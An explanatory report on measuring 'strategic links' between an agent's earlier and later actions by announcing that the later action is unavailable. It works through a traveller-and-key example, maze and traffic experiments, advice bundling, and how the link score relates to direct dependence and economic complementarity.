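# Strategically linked actions: how interventions can show that one decision sets up another

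## Set-up actions, pay-off actions and interventions

Two actions by the same agent are strategically linked when the agent takes the earlier one because of the later one. The earlier action usually has a downside that makes sense to accept only if the later action follows. For example, people save for a deposit in order to buy a house. Seeing one action follow the other does not show whether the agent had the second in mind when it took the first. One way to find out is to make the later action impossible, tell the agent before it chooses whether to take the earlier one, and see whether it still does.

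A small example includes a set-up action, a pay-off action and an intervention. A traveller can walk home by a long road in 20 minutes. Fetching a key that hangs off the road adds 3 minutes, but the key opens a door to a shortcut that saves 8. With the key and a working door, the trip takes 20 + 3 − 8 = 15 minutes. With the key and a blocked door, it takes 23. Without the key, it takes 20 whether or not the door is blocked. A traveller in a hurry therefore fetches the key when the door works, but leaves it after hearing that the door is blocked.

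The example follows *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025), which calls fetching the key the set-up decision and taking the shortcut the pay-off decision. This report calls them the set-up action and the pay-off action. The paper's strategic link score measures how much the probability of the set-up action falls once the agent knows that the pay-off action is unavailable. Hüyük, Raedler and colleagues (2026) published a later version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* under almost the same title.

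### Policies and planners

An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal, a company or a program. A state is the agent's situation, described in enough detail to determine what can happen next. In the mazes that Hüyük and Doshi-Velez use, the state is the agent's position on a grid and which keys it has picked up. Each action is a single step up, down, left or right.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. "At the fork, turn off for the key nine times out of ten" would be one line of a policy. A planner is the process that produces the policy for a given environment. It could be software that searches for the fastest route, years of habit, or a committee, and the observer may not know which.

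The two should be kept apart because a policy made for a world with a working door doesn't cover a world without one. The planner would produce a policy for that world too, and a strategic link shows up there. Suppose a second traveller collects keys and would give up 5 minutes for a new one. While the door works, the collector and the hurried traveller behave identically, fetching the key and getting home in 15 minutes. If the door is blocked and both are told, the hurried traveller leaves the key, but the collector still fetches it, since the 23-minute trip with the key, less the 5 minutes the key is worth, comes to 18, which beats the 20-minute trip without it. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez make the same point with a two-step problem in which two reward schemes lead to the same best policy, but only one makes the first action depend on the second.

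### Watching and intervening

Observing means recording what an agent does when nobody interferes, while intervening means changing something from outside and recording what follows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranked causal questions by what it takes to answer them, in three levels usually called seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes a typical seeing question as what a symptom tells us about a disease, and a typical doing question as whether an aspirin will cure my headache. Imagining covers questions about what would have happened if I had acted differently.

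Data from one level generally do not answer questions from the level above. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models (sets of equations that state how each variable depends on the others), observational data do not determine what interventions would do. For example, an observer could not tell the two travellers apart from ten years of footage of them walking home through a working door, but could do so by seeing how they respond to one announced closure.

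Observing which event comes first is a poor substitute for intervening, particularly where agents think ahead. *Why social sciences are different (1)*, a page from Columbia University, gives the example of Christmas cards. Card sales regularly precede Christmas, so a standard statistical test for whether one series precedes another would indicate that the cards cause the holiday.

A claim about a strategic link mostly belongs to the level of doing, because it is about the difference in how often the agent takes the set-up action under two arrangements that someone could in principle create. Whether this traveller would have left the key last Tuesday, given everything that actually happened that day, is a harder question and belongs to the level of imagining.

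### Removal with and without notice

Suppose a wall collapses across the doorway after the traveller has passed the key. The collapse cannot change the earlier choice about the key. It would also make no difference if the wall had collapsed the night before and the traveller had no way of knowing, because the traveller would reach the fork with the same information as on any other day and would fetch the key with the same probability. An unannounced removal of the pay-off action therefore leaves the set-up action unchanged, however strong the link between them. An announced removal can change the set-up action because the traveller learns of it before choosing.

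| The door | What the traveller expects | Fetches the key? | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | A working door | Yes | 15 minutes |
| Blocked | A working door (unannounced removal) | Yes | 23 minutes |
| Blocked | A blocked door (announced removal) | No | 20 minutes |
| Works | A blocked door (false announcement) | No | 20 minutes |

Fetching the key goes with the expectation in every row. The actual door matters only for how long the trip takes.

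*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) formally makes the same distinction, between interventions made before the agents select their policies and interventions made afterwards. For a "pre-policy" intervention, the analyst changes the game and then works out what the agents will do. For a "post-policy" intervention, the analyst first works out what the agents will do in the original game, then makes the change while keeping their policies fixed.

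*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the distinction between announced and unannounced interventions with a mouse on three squares of ice. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that goes right gets it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the experimenter lowers that probability to 0.1, a mouse that has learned of the change goes left and still gets the cheese 70% of the time, while an uninformed mouse keeps going right and gets it only 30% of the time. A mouse can learn of the change only through experience, so the experimenter announces it by keeping the new arrangement in place over many trials until the mouse has adapted. A change made in a single trial, after the learning has finished, is unannounced.

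An intervention may be announced to only some players, and the announcement may be false. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) counts an intervention as visible to an agent if that agent has an opportunity to adapt its policy to it, so the same change can be visible to one player and hidden from another. The paper applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each choose whether to betray the other. The game's designer can lower the penalty for mutual cooperation and tell only Alice, or tell Alice and then quietly restore the old penalty before Bob chooses. Alice sees the same game in both cases, so her best responses are the same, as in the bottom row of the table.

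Interventions are harder to interpret when the traveller knows their odds. Suppose a caretaker tosses a coin each day, after the traveller has passed the key, to decide whether to block the door, and the traveller knows about the coin. With the key, the trip takes 15 minutes if the door works and 23 if it is blocked. The average is 19, less than the 20 minutes the trip takes without the key, so the traveller fetches it every day. Anyone who compared open days with blocked days would find no difference in key-fetching and might conclude that the key has nothing to do with the door. If the caretaker switches to blocking the door on three days in four, the average with the key rises to 21 minutes and the traveller stops fetching it, even on days when the door turns out to work. The break-even point is a door that works three-eighths of the time, because fetching the key always adds 3 minutes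 and saves 8 only when the door works.

Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2023) make this point in general terms in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, a survey of methods for data that follow the same people or places over time. When chance decides who gets a treatment later, behaviour today cannot vary with the outcome of the draw, but it can vary with the odds if people know them. Macroeconomists therefore separate the effect of a surprise deviation from a policy rule from the effect of changing the rule itself. The effect of changing the rule is the useful one for finding a strategic link.

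### Why nothing acts backwards in time

It can sound as if the blocked door affects the past by stopping the traveller from fetching the key. Economists and epidemiologists have met the same puzzle in "difference-in-differences" studies, which compare the change over time in places that adopt a policy with the change in places that do not. Such studies often assume "no anticipation", meaning that a later treatment has no effect on earlier outcomes. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* that this assumption is empty if read literally, since standard causal models already rule out effects of the future on the past. Researchers worry instead that people will learn of a planned policy and act on it before it takes effect.

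To fix this, they give the plan its own variable, separate from the implementation and earlier than the first outcome. Their example is the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A state applies for permission to expand, insurers and residents may react, and then the expansion happens. They cite evidence consistent with insurers in Pennsylvania having changed their premiums after the state applied but before the federal government approved the expansion. Plan and implementation nearly always go together, but one can imagine an experiment that blocks the expansion after the application, or grants it without one. In the traveller example, the announcement is the plan and the obstruction is the implementation, and only the announcement comes before the choice about the key.

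A plan that is never carried out can have the same effect. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) describes how forward-looking people react to the possibility of a new policy, such as teachers who foresee a chance of early retirement and change their behaviour before any programme exists. Kenton and colleagues quote a description of agents as "ways for the future to influence the past", with the qualification that the influence runs through the agent's model of the future. The causal order stays intact because the agent acts on a model it has now, which may be wrong.

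### Three questions about the key

Fetching the key changes what the traveller can do at the door, because the lock will not open without it. This is direct dependence, and it would hold even if the traveller had picked the key up by accident.

Separately, the key makes the door more valuable by 8 minutes in this example, and the door gives the key its value to anyone in a hurry. Economists call actions that raise each other's value "complements."

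Neither fact shows that the traveller fetched the key because of the door. Fetching it for that reason would be strategic dependence, which concerns how the traveller chose.

With other numbers, the answers no longer agree. If the passage behind the door is exactly as long as the road, the key changes what the traveller can do but adds no value. If the shortcut saves 2 minutes instead of 8, the key still opens the door and makes it worth 2 minutes more. But the trip with both takes 21 minutes, longer than the trip with neither, so a traveller who cares only about time doesn't fetch the key. One who fetches it anyway has some other reason or has misjudged the distance. The collector fetches a key that opens a valuable shortcut and uses the shortcut, but would have fetched the key regardless.

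Kenton and colleagues give a starker example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock cuts the flow as well as a purpose-built plug would, but it would not have been a different size if the pipe had been wider. They propose whether something would adapt in this way as the test that separates directed influence from incidental influence.

### Doing without a model of the agent

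Hüyük and Doshi-Velez say an observer can measure their score without knowing how the agent decides. In one demonstration, they close a road in a traffic simulator and watch where drivers turn off earlier in the route, even though nobody has specified an objective for the traffic as a whole.

With this approach, the observer may not assume a utility function, such as so many points for each minute saved, or a discount rate, the rate at which a benefit counts for less the later it comes. The observer also has no access to the agent's internals. With such access, one could look up the discount factor of a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to get an idea of how far ahead it plans. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, is also ruled out because it needs an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions,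 though Hüyük and Doshi-Velez use it elsewhere in the same paper.

The experimenter still controls the agent's options and its information. They can block the door, put up a sign at the start of the road, choose on which trips to do so, and count how often the traveller turns off for the key. This requires some knowledge of the world, at least of which action comes first and how to make the other one unavailable.

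Stronger conclusions require stronger assumptions. Kenton and colleagues prove that suitable experiments can recover a complete diagram of which variables in a system are decisions and which are the goals behind them, but their proof assumes, among other things, that every agent picks the best available response in every situation. Comparing key-fetching with and without the sign doesn't require this assumption, but it shows only that the traveller's behaviour depends on the news about the door, not what the traveller wants.

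The traveller has to see, understand and believe the sign, or an announced removal becomes an unannounced one without the experimenter noticing. The sign also has to change only what the traveller expects of the door. A sign that reads "door blocked by fire" might keep people away from the key for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

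## The strategic link score

Comparing how often the traveller fetches the key with and without the sign gives two probabilities. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez define the strategic link score as the difference between them:

score = π(a | s) − π′(a | s)

A decision consists of a state s and an action a, such as being at the fork and turning off for the key. The agent's planner produces the policy π for the ordinary environment, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s under that policy. The later decision that this one sets up has its own state s̃ and action ã, which here are being at the door and going through it. The same planner produces the policy π′ under the constraint π(ã | s̃) = 0, which means that the agent never takes action ã in state s̃.

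Both terms of the formula are probabilities of the set-up action, and the pay-off action enters only through the constraint. The planner works out π′ with the constraint already in place, so the removal is announced. The hurried traveller always fetches the key when the door works and never when it is blocked, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. The collector fetches the key in both cases, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0.

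Scores lie between −1 and 1, but the possible range is narrower for any particular action. If the agent ordinarily takes an action with probability 0.3, removing a decision can lower that probability by at most 0.3 or raise it by at most 0.7. A decision's score with itself equals its ordinary probability, since removing it reduces that probability to zero.

A negative score means that the removal made the earlier action more likely. Negative scores are common because the probabilities of all the actions an agent might take in a state add up to 1 both before and after the removal, so the scores of those actions add up to 0. If fetching the key scores 1, walking past it scores −1. A less obvious case came up in the traffic simulation, where closing the main road near its end led more drivers to use its first stretch.

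The formula for the score has no term for a sacrifice, although Hüyük and Doshi-Velez introduce the score with actions that sacrifice something now for a later gain. Suppose a traveller's road home forks. The left branch crosses a bridge and takes 20 minutes, while the right branch takes 25. The traveller turns left, but would turn right after hearing that the bridge was closed. Turning left therefore scores 1 with respect to crossing the bridge, even though it is no more trouble than turning right. An observer needs to know something about how burdensome the actions are for the agent to tell whether a set-up action is also a sacrifice.

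The formula needs adjusting when actions vary continuously. Forbidding a cyclist to ride at exactly 30 km/h changes nothing, because 29.9 is still allowed. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez therefore remove a whole region of decisions, such as every traffic flow above some threshold at the last junction of a road. The score can depend on which threshold the analyst chooses. A cyclist who pumps up the tyres to ride fast might still pump them up under a speed limit of 25 km/h but not under a limit of 15. The set-up action needs similar treatment, since any exact value of a continuous quantity usually has probability zero. The analyst can instead use the probability of a range of values or, as in the traffic simulation, the share of drivers who go one way.

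### Two reward schemes with the same best policy

The two-step problem mentioned earlier shows why a policy alone doesn't determine the score. An agent starts in state S1 and acts twice. In S1, action A1 keeps it there and action A2 takes it to S2. Under reward scheme α, the agent gets 1 for A1 in either state, 0.5 for A2 in S1 and 2.5 for A2 in S2. Under scheme β, in either state, it gets 1 for A1 and 1.5 for A2. Rewards are not discounted, so a plan's value is the sum of its two rewards.

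| Plan | Total under α | Total under β |
|---|---|---|
| A2, then A2 | 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |
| A2, then A1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 |
| A1, then A1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A1, then A2 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |

Choosing A2 twice, the plan in the top row, is best under both schemes. Removing A2 in S2 rules it out. Under α, the best remaining plan is to stay in S1 and choose A1 twice, for a total of 2. The probability of starting with A2 falls from 1 to 0, so the score is 1. Under β, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez find that the agent should still start with A2 and then choose A1, for a total of 2.5. The probability stays at 1, so the score is 0.

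The result for β relies on the paper's definition of a policy, under which the agent's choice depends only on the state. An agent that chooses A1 in S1 is still in S1 at the second step, so it has to follow the same rule again, which excludes the plan in the bottom row. If the choice can also depend on the step, that plan, which starts with A1, becomes available and ties at 2.5 with the plan that starts with A2. The score could then be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how the planner breaks ties, and a coin toss would give 0.5.

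This flaw in the numbers is easy to repair. If A1 in S1 earned 0.9 instead of 1 under β, the plan in the bottom row would earn 2.4 and the tie would disappear. But the same problem can come up whenever a removal leaves several plans equally good, because the score then reflects how the planner chooses among them.

### What noisy choices do to the score

The agents so far have always chosen the better option. People make mistakes, and many programs choose partly at random. A common model of such behaviour makes an option more probable the better it is. Suppose the traveller fetches the key with probability

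1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × minutes saved))

and makes no mistakes after that. Here exp is the exponential function. If fetching the key saved nothing, the probability would be one half.

When the door works, fetching the key saves 5 minutes overall, and the traveller fetches it with probability 0.924. When the door is blocked, fetching the key adds 3 minutes, a saving of −3, and the probability is 0.182. The score is 0.924 − 0.182 = 0.742. A traveller who made no mistakes would score 1.

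If there are also coins beside the key, worth 4 minutes to the traveller, fetching the key brings the equivalent of 9 minutes when the door works and 1 minute when it doesn't. Fetching it is worthwhile either way, so a traveller who made no mistakes would always do it and score 0. The noisy traveller fetches it with probability 0.989 when the door works and 0.622 when it doesn't, a score of 0.367. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that the set-up action was worthless on its own. The pay-off action may only have made a good choice better, and noisy agents make a good choice more reliably when its advantage is larger.

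How misleading this is depends on how noisy the agent is. The next table replaces the 0.5 in the formula with a smaller and a larger number.

| Multiplier in the formula | Score for the key alone | Score for the key with coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (close to random) | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.742 | 0.367 |
| 5 (close to error-free) | 1.000 | 0.007 |

When the agent rarely errs, the score almost perfectly distinguishes a key that is useful only for the door from one that always brings a reward, but it hardly distinguishes them when the agent chooses almost at random.

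Looking at the two probabilities separately recovers some of the lost information. After the removal, the traveller fetches the key alone with probability 0.182 and the key with coins with probability 0.622. Under this choice rule, a probability above one half means that fetching the key is still worthwhile without the door. The odds of fetching the key (the probability of fetching it divided by the probability of leaving it) fall by a factor of about 55 in both cases, because the door is worth 8 minutes with or without the coins. The size of this fall therefore reflects how much value the door adds, whereas the score also depends on how attractive the key was to begin with. Both readings assume that the formula describes the traveller's choices well, which an observer who knows nothing about the planner can't take for granted.

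### Keys and doors in mazes

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez first tried the score on programs that solve small mazes. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the target. It picks up keys by walking over them and can then pass through locked doors. They planned its moves with soft value iteration, which works out how good each state is from the states it leads to, then assigns higher probabilities to better actions. They set this procedure's equivalent of the multiplier above to 100, so the agent almost never makes a mistake. To make a move unavailable, they set its reward to minus infinity and ran the procedure again.

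They then traced the agent's most probable route and scored every pair of moves along it, treating the earlier move as the set-up and the later move as the pay-off. A route of 20 moves has 190 such pairs, but scoring them requires only 19 new plans, one for each move that could be a pay-off.

Each removal forbids one direction in one cell, whatever keys the agent is carrying. Otherwise, forbidding the agent to go through a door while carrying one key would leave it free to go through with two. The mazes are also designed so that removing a single move never cuts the agent off from the target. If it did, every policy would lose a point per step forever, so all four directions would be equally good and the planner would choose each with probability 1/4. A move that the agent had previously made with certainty would then score 0.75, even if it made sense regardless of the removed move.

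The simplest maze has the same layout as the traveller's walk home. The agent's first two moves take it towards the key, and its ninth takes it through the door. Removing the ninth move stopped the agent from going for the key, but removing an unrelated move did not. The table of scores for the whole route clearly showed the link between the two early moves and the door. Nobody had to specify which moves to compare, so the method can find a set-up action as well as test a suspected one, at least when the planner can be run again.

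Two larger mazes each contained a second key. In one, the keys opened separate shortcuts, and each key had a link to its own door but not to the other key or the other door. In the other, a single shortcut required both keys, and the keys had links to each other. This is because a traveller who can't get one of the keys should leave the other. In the traveller example, if the door needs two keys and each adds 3 minutes, the trip takes 20 + 3 + 3 − 8 = 18 minutes with both keys, 23 with only one, and 20 with neither. Picking up the second key is the pay-off action in this pair, although it is also a set-up for going through the door.

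These experiments used known planners in mazes where the right answer was clear in advance. They show that the definition identifies the right links in simple cases, but not how well it works when an observer has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of trials, or when a backup option hides a link.

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez see the scores as a new kind of explanation for programs trained by reinforcement learning. Many existing methods explain a single choice by identifying the features of the current state that influenced it, such as the part of the screen that mattered most to a game-playing program. Others summarise a whole policy, for example by showing a few typical stretches of play. Both kinds of method take the policy as it stands, while a link score also depends on what the planner would have produced under other conditions. Some earlier methods explain choices in terms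 of planning by relating an action to a part of the reward or to the chance of success, whereas the link score relates actions to other actions.

### Advice that works only as a package

In the two-step problem, advice is safe to follow in part only when there is no strategic link. An agent that always chooses A1 earns 2 under either scheme. An adviser recommends A2 in both states, which would earn 3. If the agent follows the advice in S1 but keeps to A1 in S2, its total falls to 1.5 under α but rises to 2.5 under β.

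*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in advice to chess players. Recommending a strong model's optimal move assumes that the player will keep choosing optimally afterward. People often don't, and the recommended move may lead them into a position they find hard to handle.

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez tested whether an adviser could use link scores to identify which recommendations belong together. They generated 100 random environments, in each of which an agent has to travel along a line of 10 nodes. Moving to the next node gives a reward of -1, and reaching the last one gives a reward of 10. Each environment also has 5 shortcuts, which jump over several nodes at once, and 5 preparations, which the agent can carry out only at the start. Every shortcut requires a randomly selected set of the preparations.

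Each preparation costs 0.1. Jumping by a shortcut costs as much as walking the steps it spans, minus 0.2 for each preparation it requires. Suppose a shortcut spans 4 steps and requires 3 preparations. Walking costs 4. Carrying out all three preparations costs 0.3 and the jump then costs 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, for a total of 3.7. An agent that carries out only two of them can't jump and still has to walk, for a total of 0.2 + 4 = 4.2.

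The agent in the experiment uses any shortcut that is open to it but doesn't know about the preparations, so it carries one out only on advice. The adviser recommends the preparations in the best plan, in one of three ways:

- Pick-and-choose advice presents them as a plain list, from which the agent may adopt any combination.
- All-or-nothing advice tells the agent to adopt the entire list or none of it.
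- Link-aware advice, which they call "strategy-aware", bundles each preparation with any others that it has a strategic link to. The agent can choose among the bundles but has to keep each one whole.

Bundling depends on the direction of the link. Suppose one shortcut requires only preparation A, and another, further along, requires both A and B. A is useful by itself but B is useful only with A, so the link-aware adviser offers either A alone or both together.

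For each kind of advice, they calculated how well the agent would do under every combination the advice allowed. They recorded the average and the worst result, and took the mean of each over the 100 environments. With pick-and-choose advice, the worst combinations tended to leave the agent worse off than no advice. All-or-nothing advice never made the agent worse off, but brought large gains only to agents willing to adopt many changes. If the best plan has four preparations and the agent will adopt only two, the agent gains nothing. Link-aware advice was also safe, and it helped agents that adopted only a few changes. It did better both on average and in the worst case.

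Part of this success comes from the design. The worst case for pick-and-choose advice covers every possible combination, whereas the worst case for link-aware advice covers only agents that keep the bundles whole, and a real person might split a bundle despite the warning. The overall figure is also a mean of the worst cases, so it could be good even if the advice caused a loss in some environments. The adviser also had the exact planner, so it never had to estimate a link from behaviour. Still, the experiment isolates a risk that arises after a program has found a better policy, which is that someone adopts only part of it. Much earlier work on improving policies safely does not address this risk, because it tries to prevent mistakes in finding the policy, for instance by keeping it close to behaviour for which there are plenty of data.

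### Why the strongest link can score only 1/5

In the experiment, the order of the five preparations makes no difference if the best plan includes them all, so the planner gives each a 1/5 probability of coming first. That probability can't fall by more than 1/5, so the score between any two preparations can't exceed 1/5, even if each is useless without the other. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez therefore counted a link as present when the score was above 0.1, halfway between 0 and the maximum.

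For example, suppose preparations A and B open one shortcut together, while C, D and E each open their own. Removing B makes A pointless, so the probability of starting with A falls from 1/5 to 0, and the score from A to B is 0.2. The planner then splits its choice among C, D and E, and the probability of each rises from 1/5 to 1/3. The score from C to B is therefore 1/5 − 1/3, or about −0.13. It isn't zero, even though C has nothing to do with B, because removing an option can make the remaining ones more likely.

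A score of 0.2 could therefore mean a complete link between interchangeable actions, or a weak effect on an action that the agent would otherwise take every time. Dividing the score by the original probability of the set-up action helps to distinguish these cases. The link from A to B becomes 0.2/0.2 = 1, while the weak effect stays at 0.2. Another solution is to measure whether the agent does A at any time before it leaves the start, rather than whether it does A first. Removing B then lowers the probability of A from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and hardly changes the probability of C. The traveller example already works this way, since it counts trips on which the traveller fetches the key, however many steps that takes.

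### The 2026 version

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez prepared a new version with two more authors, Jonas Raedler and Leo Benac, for the August 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal. It keeps the same definition of the score, and adds a chess example and simulations of healthcare and crisis negotiation to the earlier mazes and traffic.

The 2025 preprint listed three uses for the score: explaining programs trained by reinforcement learning, making advice safer, and intervening on the options of any other kind of agent to study how it plans. The 2026 abstract keeps the first two but no longer lists the third separately, although the traffic simulation that illustrated it in the preprint is still among the examples. The emphasis has moved towards making long-term plans understandable to people.

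Negotiation is a natural place to look for strategic links, because a party may have to give something up early to make a later agreement possible. Three of the four authors also worked on *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a separate project that built games in which players make commitments they can't take back and receive their rewards only at the end. Some goals are "linear", so a player who cares about one gets a share of its value for each commitment made towards it. Others are all-or-nothing and bring no reward unless every required commitment is in place.

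Suppose a goal is worth 9 to a player, who must make three commitments to reach it, each costing 2. If the goal is linear, each commitment brings in 3 and is worth making on its own. A player who plans well would still make the first commitment if the third were removed, so the score is 0. If the goal is all-or-nothing, the first commitment loses 2 unless the other two follow, in which case the player gains 9 − 6 = 3 overall. Removing the third commitment makes the first pointless, so the score is 1, as with the two keys to a single door.

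The score also depends on how the player plans. One of the simple methods that Benac and colleagues tested values a position by its immediate pay-off and ignores future negotiations. A player who used this method and considered one commitment at a time would refuse the first step towards the all-or-nothing goal whether or not the third step was available. The score would then be 0, even though the commitments depend on each other as much as before.

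## How strategic dependence differs from direct dependence

The link score measures strategic dependence by removing the later action with notice and watching the earlier one. Direct dependence takes the opposite experiment, in which the experimenter forces the earlier action on or off and watches the later one:

direct dependence = P(later action, earlier one forced on) − P(later action, earlier one forced off)

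The hurried traveller and the collector both go through the door when they have to fetch the key, and neither can when they aren't allowed to fetch it. The direct dependence is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 for each, although the hurried traveller's link score is 1 and the collector's is 0.

If the later action happens with or without the earlier one, the experimenter can compare its results in the two cases instead of its probability. A cyclist may ride a race whether or not the tyres are properly pumped up, but will finish sooner if they are.

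### Either one without the other

Suppose a woman's walk to work takes her past a bakery. For a few months she flips a coin to decide whether to walk or take the bus. She buys bread on 30% of the days she walks and on 5% of the days she takes the bus, so the direct dependence is 0.25. Without the coin, the weather could explain the difference, because she might walk mainly on sunny days and also buy bread on those days for a picnic. She then goes back to choosing for herself, and the bakery announces that it will close for a month. She still walks as often as before, because she walks for the exercise, so the link score from walking to buying bread is 0.

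A climber is planning a trip up a mountain and will go with or without rescue insurance. Giving him the insurance or refusing to sell it to him doesn't change whether he climbs, so the direct dependence is 0. But if the park closes the mountain and tells him before he has bought the insurance, he doesn't buy it, so the link score is 1.

The insurance does change who pays for a rescue, so if the bill counts as a result of the climb, there is direct dependence in the result rather than the probability. Any agent that chooses well must show some dependence of this kind. If insurance were worth exactly as much to the climber at home as on the mountain, closing the mountain would give him no reason to go without it.

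### Four values

Two yes-or-no choices give four combinations. Each is written below as two digits, the first for the set-up action and the second for the pay-off action, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The value of each combination to the agent is the number of minutes it saves compared with the 20-minute road. A traveller who tries the door without the key finds it locked and walks on, and we assume this takes no extra time.

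| | Tries the door | Keeps to the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key | V11 = 5 | V10 = −3 |
| Leaves the key | V01 = 0 | V00 = 0 |

The complementarity between the two actions is

C = V11 − V10 − V01 + V00

which here is 5 + 3 − 0 + 0 = 8. The set-up action adds V11 − V01 if the agent also takes the pay-off action, and V10 − V00 if it doesn't. C is the difference between these two amounts. It is also the difference between what the pay-off action adds with the set-up and what it adds without, so C is the same in both directions. It can't show which action the agent took for the sake of the other.

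The two-step problem from the previous section also fits this table, with A2 at the first step as the set-up and A2 at the second step as the pay-off. Under reward scheme α, which has the strategic link, C = 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 2 = 2, so the two actions are complementary. Under β, which has no strategic link, C = 3 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 2 = 0, so they are not.

### Why a positive link implies complementarity

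If an agent makes both choices itself, knows the four values, always picks the best available plan and never faces a tie, its link score can only be 1, 0 or −1. Suppose the score is 1.

1. When the pay-off action is unavailable, the agent leaves the set-up action. Only V10 and V00 are then on offer, so V00 > V10.
2. When the pay-off action is available, the agent takes the set-up action, so the best plan is worth either V11 or V10. It can't be V10, because V00 is larger. The best plan is therefore worth V11, and in particular V11 > V01.
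3. Rearranging the formula gives C = (V11 − V01) + (V00 − V10). Both brackets are positive, so C > 0.

By the same argument with the signs reversed, a score of −1 implies C < 0. In that case the two actions are substitutes, such as packing a lunch and eating in the canteen. Announcing that the canteen is closed makes people more likely to pack a lunch.

The condition about ties is necessary. If the set-up action never affected value, C would be 0, but the planner's tie-breaking could still produce a score of 1.

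A positive score still requires C > 0 when the first choice is noisy, provided that a larger advantage always makes the set-up action more likely and the agent makes the second choice correctly. Having the pay-off option raises the value of taking the set-up action by V11 − V10, or by zero if that difference is negative. It raises the value of not taking the set-up action by V01 − V00, or by zero if that difference is negative. The score is positive only if the first gain is larger than the second, which is possible only if C > 0.

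A link points to complementarity as the agent sees it, which may differ from the true complementarity. Suppose the lock is broken and anyone can push the door open, but the traveller doesn't know this. The true value of V01 is then 8, and the true complementarity is 5 + 3 − 8 + 0 = 0. The traveller still fetches the key when the door is in use and leaves it when the door is blocked, so the score is still 1.

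### Complementarity without a link

The converse fails even for an agent that knows everything and makes no mistakes. In the next table, we change how attractive the key is by itself and keep the door the same.

| | V11 | V10 | C | Fetches it if the door works? | Fetches it if the door is blocked? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key alone | 5 | −3 | 8 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Coins worth 4 minutes beside the key | 9 | 1 | 8 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
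| Key that takes 9 minutes to fetch | −1 | −9 | 8 | No | No | 0 |

The coins from the previous section add 4 to both V11 and V10, so they cancel out of C even though they bring the score down to 0. The distant key also scores 0, but for the opposite reason. Even with the shortcut, the trip takes a minute longer than the road.

In all three rows V01 and V00 are 0, so the score is 1 exactly when the cost of the set-up action by itself lies between 0 and C. At a cost of 3, the traveller takes the key only because of the door. Below 0 the traveller would take the key anyway, and above 8 the traveller would leave it even with the door available. Complementarity measures how much the door could add to the value of taking the key, and the link score shows whether that addition changes the decision.

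### Measuring complementarity by experiment

To estimate C, an experimenter can assign each trip at random to one of the four combinations, make the traveller follow the assignment, and average the results for each combination. The estimate is the average for both actions, minus the average for each action alone, plus the average for neither. Researchers often get the same number as the coefficient on the product of the two actions in a regression that also includes each action separately.

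The estimate of C is fairly imprecise because it combines four averages. If trip times have a standard deviation of 4 minutes and there are 25 trips in each cell, the standard error of C is √(4 × 16/25) = 1.6 minutes. With the same 100 trips, the average effect of the key, across trips with and without the door, has a standard error of 0.8 minutes. Estimating C that precisely would take four times as many trips.

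Unlike the link score, this experiment requires a measure of how well each trip went. Minutes are enough here, even with the coins, because the coins don't affect C. But if the traveller also enjoys a garden behind the door, minutes alone would understate V11 and therefore C. However, the experiment requires no assumption about how the traveller chooses, because the traveller doesn't choose. For the same reason, it can't show why anyone would fetch the key.

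With more than two actions, the complementarity between two of them can depend on the others. Suppose the door needs two keys, each of which takes 3 minutes to fetch, and the shortcut saves 8 minutes. If the traveller tries the door, the complementarity between the keys is 2 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 8. If the traveller keeps to the road, it is −6 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 0. If the traveller tried the door on half of the trips and the experimenter didn't account for this, the experimenter would report 4, which is wrong in both cases. With three yes-or-no actions, there are three pairs to check, each with and without the remaining action, which makes six conditions. Lokshin, Carree and Belderbos (2007), in *Testing for complementarity and substitutability in the case of multiple practices*, criticise studies of firms for relying on potentially biased estimates for pairs of practices, and develop a test that considers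 all the conditions together.

### When firms choose for themselves

Economists who study how companies organise themselves can rarely assign practices at random, so they rely on data about what firms have chosen. They mainly use two tests for complementarity between two practices. A performance test checks whether firms that use both practices have especially high profits or productivity. An adoption test checks whether firms that use one practice are more likely to use the other.

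Either test can mislead. *Structural models of complementary choices* (2014) gives the example of detergent and fabric softener. If people who buy one tend to buy the other, the products may be complements, or something the researcher hasn't observed may raise demand for both. For example, a household with small children might do more laundry.

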